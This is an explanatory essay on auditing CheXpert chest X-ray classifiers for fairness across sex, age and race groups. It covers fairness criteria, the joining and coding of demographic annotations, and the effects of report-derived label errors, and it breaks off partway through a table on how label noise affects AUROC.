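# Auditing the Fairness of CheXpert Chest X-Ray Classifiers by Sex, Age and Race with AUROC

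## What is audited and what counts as fair

CheXpert is a public collection of chest X-rays. Researchers use it to train classifiers, programs that estimate from an image whether a patient has a condition such as fluid around the lungs. A fairness audit of such a classifier compares how well it works for patients of different sex, age and race. The result depends a good deal on how the auditors define good performance and which differences between groups they consider unfair.

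### The images and the classifier

Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides 224,316 labelled chest radiographs of 65,240 patients for training classifiers. The images come from inpatient and outpatient examinations at Stanford Hospital between October 2002 and July 2017. A program derived the labels from the radiologists' written reports.

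The labels cover 14 observations. Twelve are pathologies, including pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), pneumothorax (air in the same space) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The other two are Support Devices, for things such as tubes and pacemakers, and No Finding, for a radiograph without reported disease. A study is one examination, which can include a frontal and a side view. In the training set, 40% of studies have a positive label for pleural effusion and 2.4% have one for pneumonia. Fewer than one in eleven has the label No Finding.

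The usual classifier is DenseNet-121, a neural network with 121 layers. Irvin and colleagues compared it with three other designs and got the best results from it. They used images of 320 by 320 pixels. Most of the network is an encoder, which turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. For each finding, a final layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is large when an image with the finding scores near 0 or an image without it scores near 1. The score is meant to be a probability, so about 70% of the images that score 0.7 for pleural effusion should show one.

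Not every audit uses this exact network. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each finding. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) kept a range of public encoders fixed and fitted only the final step. An audit result therefore applies to the particular classifier tested, and the phrase "the CheXpert classifier" is imprecise.

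These programs can perform very well on average. On 500 test studies, with the consensus of five radiologists as the reference, the model of Irvin and colleagues outperformed all three of the other radiologists in the comparison on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion. But an average over all patients can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 5% of the images that show a finding, and the classifier detects the finding in 50% of those images, against 80% in everyone else's. The overall detection rate is then 78.5%, only 1.5 percentage points lower than if the group had matched everyone else. An audit measures performance separately within each group to find such differences.

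A classifier that receives only pixels, not the patient's race, can still be unfair by race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that leaving out a protected attribute (the characteristic that defines the groups) gives no protection, because other features of the data can reveal it.

### From a score to an error

A doctor who wants a yes or no answer needs a decision threshold, the score at or above which the classifier calls an image positive. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues chose a threshold at which the classifier detected 80% of the images with the finding in a separate validation set, and applied the same threshold to every group.

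Four counts describe a classifier's results at a given threshold. The counts below are invented, for a classifier that reads 1,000 images from each of two groups, with pleural effusion twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Effusion, called positive | Effusion, called negative | No effusion, called positive | No effusion, called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 80 | 60 | 540 |
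| Group B | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the classifier classifies as positive. It is 0.80 in both groups (320 of 400 images in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that are classified as positive. It is 0.10 in both groups (60 of 600 images in group A and 80 of 800 in group B). A false positive is a false alarm for most findings, but for No Finding it is a sick patient classified as healthy.

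The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the finding higher than a randomly chosen image without it. It does not depend on a choice of threshold.

### Equal performance or the best for the worst-off

The most common definition of fairness in this literature is equal performance across groups, often called group fairness. An auditor picks a measure, computes it for each group and reports the group gap, which is the largest value minus the smallest. The auditor can use any of the measures above, but the choice matters because two groups can have the same AUROC and quite different error rates. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall, both for patients with the finding and for those without it, and the same threshold is used for both groups.

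Hardt and colleagues named the stricter condition for decisions "equalized odds". It requires a classifier's decision to be independent of the protected attribute given the true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal sensitivity and equal FPR in all groups. The decisions for the two groups in the table meet this condition. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity.

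Neither condition requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive. This requirement is called demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues argue against it because it can rule out even a perfect classifier, which equalized odds always permits. The argument is easy to accept in radiology. If 40% of one group and 20% of another have an effusion, a classifier that makes no mistakes will label 40% and 20% positive, as it should.

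A bad classifier can satisfy equalized odds. One that calls every image negative has a sensitivity of 0 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it meets the criterion. More realistically, a developer can close a gap between groups by making the classifier worse for the group it performed best on.

Minimax fairness is a response to this problem. It sets aside the distance between groups and looks at the worst-off group alone. Among the available classifiers *h*, one chooses the classifier whose largest group error is smallest:

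minimise over *h* the maximum over groups *g* of error(*h*, *g*)

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) states that equalising errors across groups never gives any group a lower error than minimax does, and can give one a much higher error. Suppose that a minimax classifier has an error of 0.10 in one group and 0.20 in the other. No other classifier of the same type could have an error of 0.15 in both, because its worst-group error would be below 0.20 and the first classifier would not be minimax. Any classifier of that type that equalises the errors must therefore have an error of at least 0.20 in both groups.

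Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from another US hospital, and tested several methods that push a network towards equalized odds. The methods could achieve this, but performance fell for every group. They conclude that minimax fairness and the causes of gaps between groups deserve more attention in medicine.

Hardt and colleagues, however, defend equalized odds partly because a developer who cannot benefit from high accuracy in the majority alone has a reason to collect better data on everyone else. Minimax fairness gives a weaker incentive, and a classifier with a wide gap between groups can satisfy it if no alternative would do better for the worst-off group. Minimax fairness is also hard to verify, because nobody knows the lowest worst-group error that any classifier could reach on chest radiographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore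 use the definition only in relative form, counting one classifier as fairer than another if its worst group does better.

The objection to levelling down seems decisive for a diagnostic tool, because a patient gains nothing when the classifier starts to miss more disease in somebody else. The gap in AUROC between groups is still the natural thing to measure first, since it shows where to look. But the gap can shrink without the classifier improving for any group, so an auditor should always report each group's AUROC beside it.

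Even a real gap between groups doesn't settle whether a classifier is unfair. Lotfinia and colleagues note that a significant difference between groups in their own tests does not identify its cause. Hardt and colleagues' fairness criterion uses only the labels, predictions and group memberships, and they prove more generally that quite different situations, which we might judge differently, can produce identical statistics for these. Zhang and colleagues add that if one group has both a higher sensitivity and a higher FPR, one cannot say which group is at a disadvantage without deciding how bad each kind of error is.

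### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The definitions so far concern errors, but a doctor who reads the score itself wants it to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the images that score 0.3, for example, have the finding. If this holds within each group, a score of 0.3 means the same thing for a man as for a woman.

Calibration within groups and equal error rates are both desirable, but a classifier generally can't have both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for a version of equal error rates that applies to scores. This version, called balance, requires that images with the finding have the same average score in both groups, and that images without it do too.

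The reason takes only a little algebra. Let *x* be the average score of images with the finding and *y* the average score of images without it. Balance says that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Now take a group with prevalence *p*, the share of its images that carry the finding. Its average score over all images is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. If the scores are calibrated, this average must equal *p*, which rearranges to

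*y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

In group A, where *p* is 0.4, the formula gives *y* = 0.67(1 − *x*). In group B, where *p* is 0.2, it gives *y* = 0.25(1 − *x*). Both equations can hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that every image with the finding scores 1 and every other image scores 0. So the conditions can all hold only when prediction is perfect or prevalence is the same in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only when the data come close to one of these two cases. They name medical testing as a setting where the problem arises, since some diseases are much more common in some groups than in others.

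A related result applies to yes-or-no decisions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics had shown that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Defenders had replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. Both sides were right about the numbers. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive calls that are correct. Then in any group

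FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV but different prevalence, they can't also have both the same sensitivity and the same FPR unless the classifier makes no errors. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one of these three measures had to differ between the groups.

The table shows the same conflict, starting from two groups with identical error rates. A positive call is correct in 320 of 380 cases in group A (84%) but in only 160 of 240 in group B (67%). A radiologist who follows up every positive call will find nothing about one time in six in group A and one time in three in group B. To reach 84% in group B at the same sensitivity, the classifier would need an FPR of 0.0375 for that group, which would violate equalized odds.

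*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution that separates the score from the decision and requires calibrated scores but equal error rates in the decisions. On COMPAS, this removed the imbalance in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. For radiographs, one could try thresholds that differ by group, which Hardt and colleagues had already proposed as a way to reach equalized odds. But the hospital would then have to use each patient's race or sex to decide what counts as a positive image, which many people will find hard to accept. Chouldechova's equation would also still apply to the decisions, so a positive call would still indicate a different probability that the finding is present in different groups.

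When prevalence differs between groups, almost any classifier will fail some test of fairness, and its developer can point to another test that it passes. An auditor therefore has to say in advance which kind of equality matters for the intended use.

### Who asks for an audit

Companies that want to sell such software in the United States have the most immediate reason to carry out an audit. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends that they explain how a device performs across important subgroups, including sex, age, race and ethnicity. Its example measures include AUROC, sensitivity and specificity (one minus the FPR), and it recommends confidence intervals for all estimates. It also recommends that the subgroup analysis cover every threshold at which a device can run. The draft is not binding, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize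 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 studies of 252 radiology products for *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*. According to Osaka Metropolitan University, only 77 of those studies gave both demographic details and results by subgroup.

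To audit a classifier on CheXpert, the auditor first links each patient to their sex, age and race, then chooses the findings, labels and test images. The auditor next computes the AUROC for each group and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. AUROC does not measure sensitivity and FPR at the decision threshold, so the auditor checks those separately. If a gap remains, the auditor first examines age, prevalence, radiograph view and hospital as possible causes, then whether the encoder has picked up race and sex from the image. After that, the auditor looks at combined groups, such as older Black women, and at groups for which no labels exist. The auditor has to repeat the audit after any attempt to close a gap.

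## Attaching sex, age and race to each patient

An auditor can't compare groups until every image is labeled with the patient's sex, age and race. For CheXpert, these details come from three separate releases, and an audit that uses only the first cannot examine race.

### Where the annotations are

The original 2019 release includes a table with one row per image. Each row contains the image's file path, the patient's sex and age, the radiograph view and the labels for the 14 observations. The table has no column for race.

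Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) later released race labels in a separate spreadsheet, *CheXpert Demo Data*. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, had found that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and announced that they would publish the race labels they had collected for CheXpert. Le, Chung and Canonigo (2023) print part of the spreadsheet in *Determining Race from Chest X-Rays*. The full spreadsheet has 65,401 rows and five columns, for the patient's identifier, gender, age at the X-ray, primary race and ethnicity (whether the patient is Hispanic or Latino).

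The third and fullest release, *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), added the radiologists' reports and eight facts about each patient: age, sex, race, ethnicity, type of insurance, body mass index, whether the patient has died and whether they need an interpreter. It covers 64,725 patients but lacks 186 studies from the original release because the team could not recover the reports. The licence permits research but not commercial use, so a company that wants to audit a product should first check whether it may use the data.

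CheXpert Plus gives each patient's insurance as of February 2024, more than six years after the last X-ray in the dataset, so I would leave comparisons by insurance out of an audit. Researchers often use insurance as a rough indicator of income, since people on Medicaid, a public programme, tend to have low incomes. But a patient's insurance may have changed since the X-ray. Someone who was 55 and privately insured at an X-ray in 2010 would have been 68 or 69 by February 2024 and probably on Medicare, the public programme for people over 65. Lotfinia and colleagues use this field to compare insurance groups on CheXpert, but such a comparison is little guide to patients' circumstances at the time of the X-ray.

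In one of the best-known audits, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether classifiers wrongly label sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. They could compare patients by race, insurance, sex and age on MIMIC-CXR, but only by sex and age on CheXpert, because its release included no other demographic data. Their results for Black and Hispanic patients therefore come from MIMIC-CXR, which was collected at a Boston hospital, and are not evidence about race in CheXpert.

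Some researchers still work without the later files. *MultiFair* (2025), which presents a method for training fairer medical classifiers, compares only men and women on CheXpert and gives the absence of race annotations as the reason. The original download does lack them, but Le and colleagues had already used the Demo file two years earlier.

### Joining the files

The path to each image contains a patient identifier, such as "patient00001", and the Demo file lists the same identifiers. The auditor extracts the identifier from the path, looks it up in the Demo file and assigns the patient's race and ethnicity to the image. Le and colleagues joined the files this way. In CheXpert Plus, an identifier created during de-identification links each study to the demographic data.

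Age should come from the original table, which records it for each study, because the Demo file has only one row, and so one age, per patient. The second patient in the original table was 83 at one study and 87 at another. A patient whose age changes between studies can belong to two age bands, and Lotfinia and colleagues count such a patient in both.

The original training table covers 64,540 patients, fewer than the number of rows in the Demo file, so some rows match no training image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work by Banerjee's team, reports 65,400 CheXpert patients, but its counts by race add up to 65,428. The difference is tiny, but if a patient appears twice in the Demo file, a simple join will duplicate all of that patient's images. Before going further, the auditor should confirm that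 each identifier occurs once and that the join leaves the number of images unchanged.

Both files list each patient as male or female, so after the join the auditor can also run a quick check by counting how often the two entries differ. Frequent differences would suggest an error in the join or in the records.

### Who is in the data

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful description of the groups. The study used the same patients as Gichoya and colleagues, but included only those of three races.

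| Group | Patients | Images | Share of images | Mean age | Women's share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33,338 | 99,027 | 78% | 64 | 40% |
| Asian | 6,642 | 18,830 | 15% | 61 | 43% |
| Black | 2,904 | 9,261 | 7% | 56 | 49% |
| All | 42,884 | 127,118 | 100% | 63 | 41% |

The last three columns count images, so a patient with ten images counts ten times. An audit should report both image and patient counts, because the share of each group can differ between them. *Risk of bias in chest radiography deep learning foundation models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), a second paper on the same sample, reports 23,623 male and 19,261 female patients. Women are 45% of the patients but 41% of the images, because men had 3.2 images each on average and women had 2.7.

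Black patients in this sample are on average eight years younger than White patients, and more of their images show women. A gap in AUROC between these groups could therefore partly reflect age or sex. The test set also contains only 879 Black patients, and just 312 of their images are labeled No Finding, so any estimate for that label in this group will be imprecise.

### What each coding merges or drops

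The composition in the table depends on decisions the researchers made before training any models. The race column of the Demo file has 23 different entries, not counting blanks. White patients appear under four of them ("White", "White or Caucasian", "White, Hispanic" and "White, non-Hispanic"). Another, "Asian - Historical Conv", looks like a leftover from the conversion of an older record system. Researchers have to combine these entries into a few groups, and published audits have done so in quite different ways.

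Two recent papers mark the extremes. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) treats Hispanic patients as a group of their own. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, divide all patients into White and Non-White, and into younger and older than 60. (A misprint in their paper gives the older group as "> 20".)

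| Audit | Race groups on CheXpert | Age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | None | 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, over 80 |
| Glocker and colleagues | White, Asian, Black | No bands in the table of groups |
| *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian | 18–40, 40–60, 60–80, over 80 |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | White, Black, Asian | Under 40, 40–59, 60–79, 80 or older |
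| Sun and colleagues | White, Non-White | Under 60, over 60 |

Keeping only three race groups excludes about a third of the patients. Gichoya and colleagues count 36,765 White, 7,096 Asian and 3,147 Black patients in CheXpert, and list the race of another 18,420 (28.2% of the total) as "Unknown". Their table has no row for other races, so "Unknown" presumably includes Native American patients, Pacific Islanders and patients recorded as "Other", as well as those with no race on record. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports the same 28.2% and also keeps only Black, White and Asian patients. White patients make up 56% of CheXpert but 78% of Glocker and colleagues' sample, because that sample leaves out patients outside the three groups.

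The three-group coding works worst for Hispanic patients. Gichoya and colleagues say they excluded these patients because the hospitals in their study recorded Hispanic ethnicity differently. Le and colleagues say they followed that team's code, but they put "White, Hispanic" under White. Many other Hispanic patients seem to have no usable race. Le and colleagues print ten rows of the Demo file, and all four Hispanic patients in those rows have "Other" or "Other, Hispanic" as their race. A coding based only on race will therefore count some Hispanic patients as White and drop others, and the audit won't show how the classifier performs for either group.

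The CheXpert test set in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* has 20,531 entries. Of these, 2,342 belong to Hispanic patients (1,350 men and 992 women), about twice the 1,140 for Black patients. Even the paper's race coding leaves 3,647 entries, or 18%, outside its four groups.

Lotfinia and colleagues also meant to compare Hispanic patients, but all 552 in their test data came from MIMIC-CXR. They probably found none in CheXpert because they took race from the race field of CheXpert Plus, which stores Hispanic ethnicity in a separate field. However, they handle missing data better than most. They exclude patients with no recorded race from the race comparison but keep them in the comparisons by sex and age.

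The division into White and Non-White keeps more patients in the audit but can hide the very gap it is looking for. In Glocker and colleagues' sample, two thirds of the images from patients who are not White come from Asian patients. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of pleural effusions in White and Asian patients but only 65% in Black patients. The sample has 7,953 images with an effusion from Asian patients and 3,076 from Black patients, so the sensitivity for the merged group would be

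(7,953 × 0.80 + 3,076 × 0.65) / (7,953 + 3,076) = 0.76

The audit would report a gap of 4 percentage points when Black patients face one of 15.

Sun and colleagues' paper gives no rule for handling patients of unknown race. If an auditor counted everyone not recorded as White as Non-White, 64% of the Non-White group would be people whose race is "Unknown", by Gichoya and colleagues' figures.

A single cut at age 60 has a similar effect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that 14% of CheXpert images come from patients under 40, 31% from those between 40 and 60, 39% from those between 60 and 80, and 16% from those over 80. More than two thirds of the under-60 images therefore come from middle-aged patients, whose results will dominate that group. Yet among the age groups in CheXpert, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the most underdiagnosis in patients aged 20 to 40.

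Coarse groups are reasonable for comparing combinations of sex, race and age, as Sun and colleagues wanted to do. Two categories for each already make eight groups, and using four races and four age bands would make 32, some of them nearly empty. But this doesn't justify using the merged groups when comparing patients by race or age alone.

### How far to trust the records

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends both on how people identify themselves and on how others see them. Race is still useful in an audit because, as they point out, discrimination is based on racial identity and not on genetic ancestry, which doctors rarely know. Self-reported race is therefore a sensible variable for finding out whether a classifier serves some people worse, though it is poorly suited to explaining why. A gap between racial groups is not evidence of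 a biological difference.

Stanford AIMI describes the CheXpert race labels as self-reported, but whether patients actually reported their own race depends on how the hospital filled in its records. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reviews studies from other American hospitals in which clerks decided a patient's race themselves, often from the surname or appearance. Staff feel awkward about asking, and in one survey 28% of respondents were uncomfortable sharing this information with a clerk or administrator.

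The resulting errors can be large. At two clinics in New York City, 33% and 22% of the patients surveyed identified themselves differently from how they were recorded in the clinic's database. In a New York healthcare system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on record, and 66.5% of those who entered their own details chose categories that differed from their records. A study of patients admitted to two different hospitals found that the two usually agreed on who was White and who was Black, but agreed poorly on everyone else.

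None of these figures comes from Stanford, and several of the studies are more than twenty years old, so I would not use them to estimate the error rate in CheXpert. They do suggest that the White and Black labels are more reliable than the Asian label, and that the labels for small groups such as Pacific Islanders are the least reliable.

Random errors in the race column usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.80 for White patients and 0.70 for Black patients, and a fifth of the patients recorded as Black are White. The measured sensitivity for the Black group would be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 8. Finding no gap is therefore weaker evidence of fairness when the labels are poor. Errors that are not random could make the gap look larger or smaller. Tsalidis and colleagues note that race is hard to collect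 in critical care, for instance, so patients without a recorded race may be sicker than the rest.

The categories also change. Federal standards from 1997 listed five races and, as a separate question, two ethnicities. The government revised these standards in March 2024, after a debate about whether to merge the two questions. Supporters of a merger pointed out that many people see race and ethnicity as the same thing. Opponents feared that it would force Afro-Latino patients to choose between being Black and being Latino. An auditor who merges the race and ethnicity columns of the Demo file faces the same choice when classifying these patients.

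Tsalidis and colleagues want hospitals to let patients report their own race and ethnicity, before the visit if possible, to explain why they are asking, and to train the staff who ask. They ask less of developers. Anyone who builds a medical AI system with such data should state where the data came from, how the hospital collected them, and whether any missing values were estimated. Developers who don't know how the data were collected should say so, and say that they cannot vouch for the quality. These disclosures take a few sentences, and I see no good reason for an audit to omit them.

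CheXpert's original table records sex in a column called "Sex", while the Demo file uses "GENDER". Researchers use both words for what appears to be the same entry, male or female. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write "sex" to match the source data. They add that gender presentation plays a large role in social bias, but that hospitals do not routinely collect it. An audit of CheXpert can therefore compare patients by recorded sex, but it can't show how a classifier performs for transgender or non-binary patients, because nothing in these columns identifies them.

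### A recommended coding

The auditor should use the sex entry in the original table and call it recorded sex. The four age bands used by Lotfinia and colleagues are a good choice because they have clear boundaries, whereas bands such as "20–40" and "40–60" leave it unclear where a 40-year-old belongs. They also avoid a separate band for patients under 20, who account for less than 1% of the images.

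For race and ethnicity I recommend six groups, built from both columns of the Demo file.

| Group | Entries it contains |
|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | Anyone with Hispanic ethnicity in either column, whatever their race |
| White | The remaining White entries |
| Black | The remaining Black entries |
| Asian | The remaining Asian entries, including "Asian - Historical Conv" |
| Other | Native American, Pacific Islander and "Other" entries that are not Hispanic |
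| Not recorded | "Unknown", "Race and Ethnicity Unknown", "Patient Refused" and blanks |

A text search for "Hispanic" also matches "non-Hispanic", so using it alone will put most of the hospital's patients in the Hispanic group. Patients recorded as White with unknown ethnicity stay in the White group, which will therefore include some Hispanic patients.

The auditor should compute a separate AUROC for the "Not recorded" group. These patients have images and labels like everyone else, and an audit that dropped them would not show whether the classifier does much worse for them. The "Other" group mixes people with little in common, so its result is hard to interpret, but the auditor should at least report how many patients it contains. Because the coding places Black Hispanic patients in the Hispanic group, the auditor should also repeat the race comparison ignoring ethnicity and report whether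 the result changes.

The audit should name the release that supplied each attribute and list every entry assigned to each group. It should give the number of patients and images in every group, and the number lost at each step from the original release to the final test set. Along the lines that Tsalidis and colleagues propose, the audit could accurately say that Stanford describes the race labels as self-reported, that the auditor does not know how staff collected them, and that nobody should assume they are free of error.

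## Choosing the findings, labels and test images

After assigning every image to a group, the auditor needs correct answers to compare with the classifier's scores. For nearly all CheXpert images, the only answers available are labels that a program derived from the radiologists' reports. The program makes mistakes, and if it makes more of them for one group than for another, the audit can show a gap that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

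### How the labeler works

The CheXpert labeler, written by Irvin and colleagues, follows fixed rules. It first searches the report's Impression section, where the radiologist summarizes the examination, for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. Each match counts as a mention of one of the findings.

The labeler then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It checks for some expressions of uncertainty, then for negations, then for other expressions of uncertainty. If it checked for negations first, it would match the word "exclude" in a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and record that the patient has no pneumothorax. The labeler treats a mention as positive if it matches none of the rules.

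Finally, the labeler combines the mentions into one label per finding. A single positive mention makes the label positive. If there is none, a single uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if all the mentions are negative, the label is negative. If the radiologist did not mention a finding, its label is blank. The exception is No Finding, which the labeler assigns when it has classified no pathology as positive or uncertain. So if the phrase list lacks the words for a patient's only abnormality, the labeler will record No Finding for a sick patient.

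All images in a study share the same labels because they share a report. A small effusion may be visible only in the lateral image, but the frontal image will also be labeled positive.

### Uncertain and blank labels

Radiologists often express uncertainty about findings. In the training set, 15.7% of studies have an uncertain label for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), about as many as have a positive one. For consolidation (fluid or other material replacing the air in part of a lung), uncertain labels outnumber positive ones by almost two to one.

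Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of handling these labels in training. They measured AUROC on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images.

| Uncertain labels in training | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.818 | 0.938 | 0.828 |
| Counted as negative | 0.811 | 0.932 | 0.840 |
| Counted as positive | 0.858 | 0.899 | 0.832 |
| Replaced by the predictions of an earlier model | 0.833 | 0.939 | 0.831 |
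| Treated as a third class | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.854 |

No single rule for uncertain labels suits every finding. For atelectasis, counting them as positive gave a significantly higher AUROC than counting them as negative (0.858 against 0.811). For consolidation, counting them as positive gave the lowest AUROC of the five approaches, although that difference was not significant. The way radiologists write reports probably explains this. "Possible atelectasis" usually means that atelectasis is the best explanation of the image. Reports also often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain, and the radiologists who looked at the images often decided that these patients had atelectasis and not consolidation.

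These results concern training, but the auditor must also decide how to treat uncertain labels in the test set, usually without a radiologist to settle them. Recent audits have made different choices. Zhang and colleagues count uncertain labels for pneumothorax and fracture as negative. Lotfinia and colleagues exclude an image from the test for any finding on which its label is uncertain. However, they worked from a version of CheXpert that already lacked 39,323 images, about 18% of the dataset, because each had an uncertain label for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), lung opacity, lung lesion, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) or pneumonia. Their test for pleural effusion therefore excludes many patients who had a clear label for effusion but an uncertain one for cardiomegaly.

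Leaving out images with uncertain labels makes the test easier because it removes many borderline cases. It can also affect the comparison between groups. If radiologists hedge more about older patients, who often have several conditions at once, the audit will drop more difficult images from the oldest group and overstate the classifier's performance there. A reasonable approach is to exclude each image only from the findings for which its label is uncertain, report the share of images this removes from each group, and repeat the analysis with uncertain labels counted as positive and then as negative. A gap that appears under only one of these three treatments is weak evidence that the classifier performs differently across groups.

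Auditors have less choice about how to treat blanks. Lotfinia and colleagues count them as negative, and without doing so an auditor would have few negatives for many findings. By Chambon and colleagues' counts for CheXpert Plus, only 0.6% of images have a negative label for atelectasis, while 69.4% have a blank. If the auditor dropped the blanks and the uncertain labels, 96% of the remaining images would be positive. Radiologists rule out pneumothorax much more often, so 25% of images have a negative label for it, but blanks are still more than twice as common. Counting blanks as negative will mislabel some patients, because a blank means only that the radiologist did not mention the finding in the Impression. Some of these patients will have a mild or long-standing abnormality that the radiologist did not think worth repeating.

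### How often the labels are wrong

A label can be wrong because the labeler extracted it incorrectly from the report, or because the report does not match what another radiologist would see in the image.

Irvin and colleagues had two radiologists label 1,000 reports by hand to measure how well the labeler read them. They scored the labeler with F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect labeler. F1 was only 0.769 for No Finding. It was above 0.99 for detecting mentions of pleural effusion, but the two scores are not quite comparable, because a detected mention counts as correct even if the labeler then confuses positive with negative. F1 was 0.707 for recognizing that a mention of effusion was uncertain.

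The labeler agrees much less with the images than with the reports. Chambon and colleagues compared it with radiologists' readings of 339 reports and of the images from 154 studies. Averaged over the 14 labels, F1 was 0.92 for the reports and 0.35 for the images. (Judging by the original CheXpert paper, their description of the two sets seems to swap who labeled which.) They conclude that labels derived from reports may not be reliable enough for training image classifiers.

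The figure of 0.35 probably makes the labels for common findings look worse than they are. The calculation weights rare and common findings equally, although a rare finding may have only a handful of true cases among 154 studies. It also counts every uncertain label as positive. The radiologists who labelled the images did not have the patient's history or earlier X-rays, which a hospital radiologist often has when writing a report, so some of the disagreement may come from that extra information. In Irvin and colleagues' comparison on five fairly common findings, the labels did about as well as individual radiologists on most of them, provided that every uncertain label was resolved in the labeler's favour.

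A newer program, CheXbert, uses a language model instead of hand-written rules. Chambon and colleagues got their best agreement with the images, an F1 of 0.44, by running CheXbert on the Findings section, where the radiologist describes the image in detail. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) gets its labels this way for an audit of MIMIC-CXR. This is less useful on CheXpert, because only 47,328 of the 187,711 reports have a Findings section, and an audit restricted to them would lose about three quarters of the studies.

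In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists reviewed a subset of the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and disagreed substantially with those labels. One MIMIC-CXR report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the labeler recorded pneumonia as present.

For an audit, however, the overall error rate matters less than whether it differs between groups. Zhang and colleagues checked this most directly. They took 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labeler had marked No Finding, about 200 from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups (White, Black and other), and a radiologist read the text of each one. Only 64.1% of the reports described a patient with no finding. This share did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or their combinations, but it did differ by age, with the most accurate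 labels for patients aged 18 to 40 and the least accurate for those over 80. The classifiers also performed worst on the oldest patients, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that label errors may cause part of that gap.

They did not do this check on CheXpert, and auditors should not apply their figure to it. The two hospitals' radiologists write differently, and Zhang and colleagues cite an F1 for No Finding of 0.543 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.769 on CheXpert. The labeler also marks 40% of MIMIC-CXR images as No Finding but only 10% of CheXpert images. CheXpert Plus has now made the Stanford reports available, so an audit that relies on No Finding should repeat the check on them.

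*From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement between radiologists on the 500 CheXpert test studies that eight radiologists had each labelled from the images. Individual radiologists departed from the majority 9.3% of the time for men and 9.6% for women, 8.8% for patients under 70 and 10.0% for older patients, and 9.6% for White patients and 8.7% for Asian patients. Mottez and colleagues infer that label noise is probably not a major cause of gaps between groups. That conclusion goes too far, because the figures measure how consistently radiologists read images, not how often the labeler misreads reports, and the paper gives no figure for Black patients.

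### What label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that a share *a* of the images labelled positive are really negative, and a share *b* of those labelled negative are really positive. Suppose also that the labelling errors are random among images with the same true answer. The measured AUROC is the chance that a random image labelled positive scores higher than a random image labelled negative. Each of the two labels can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

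| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | True AUROC |
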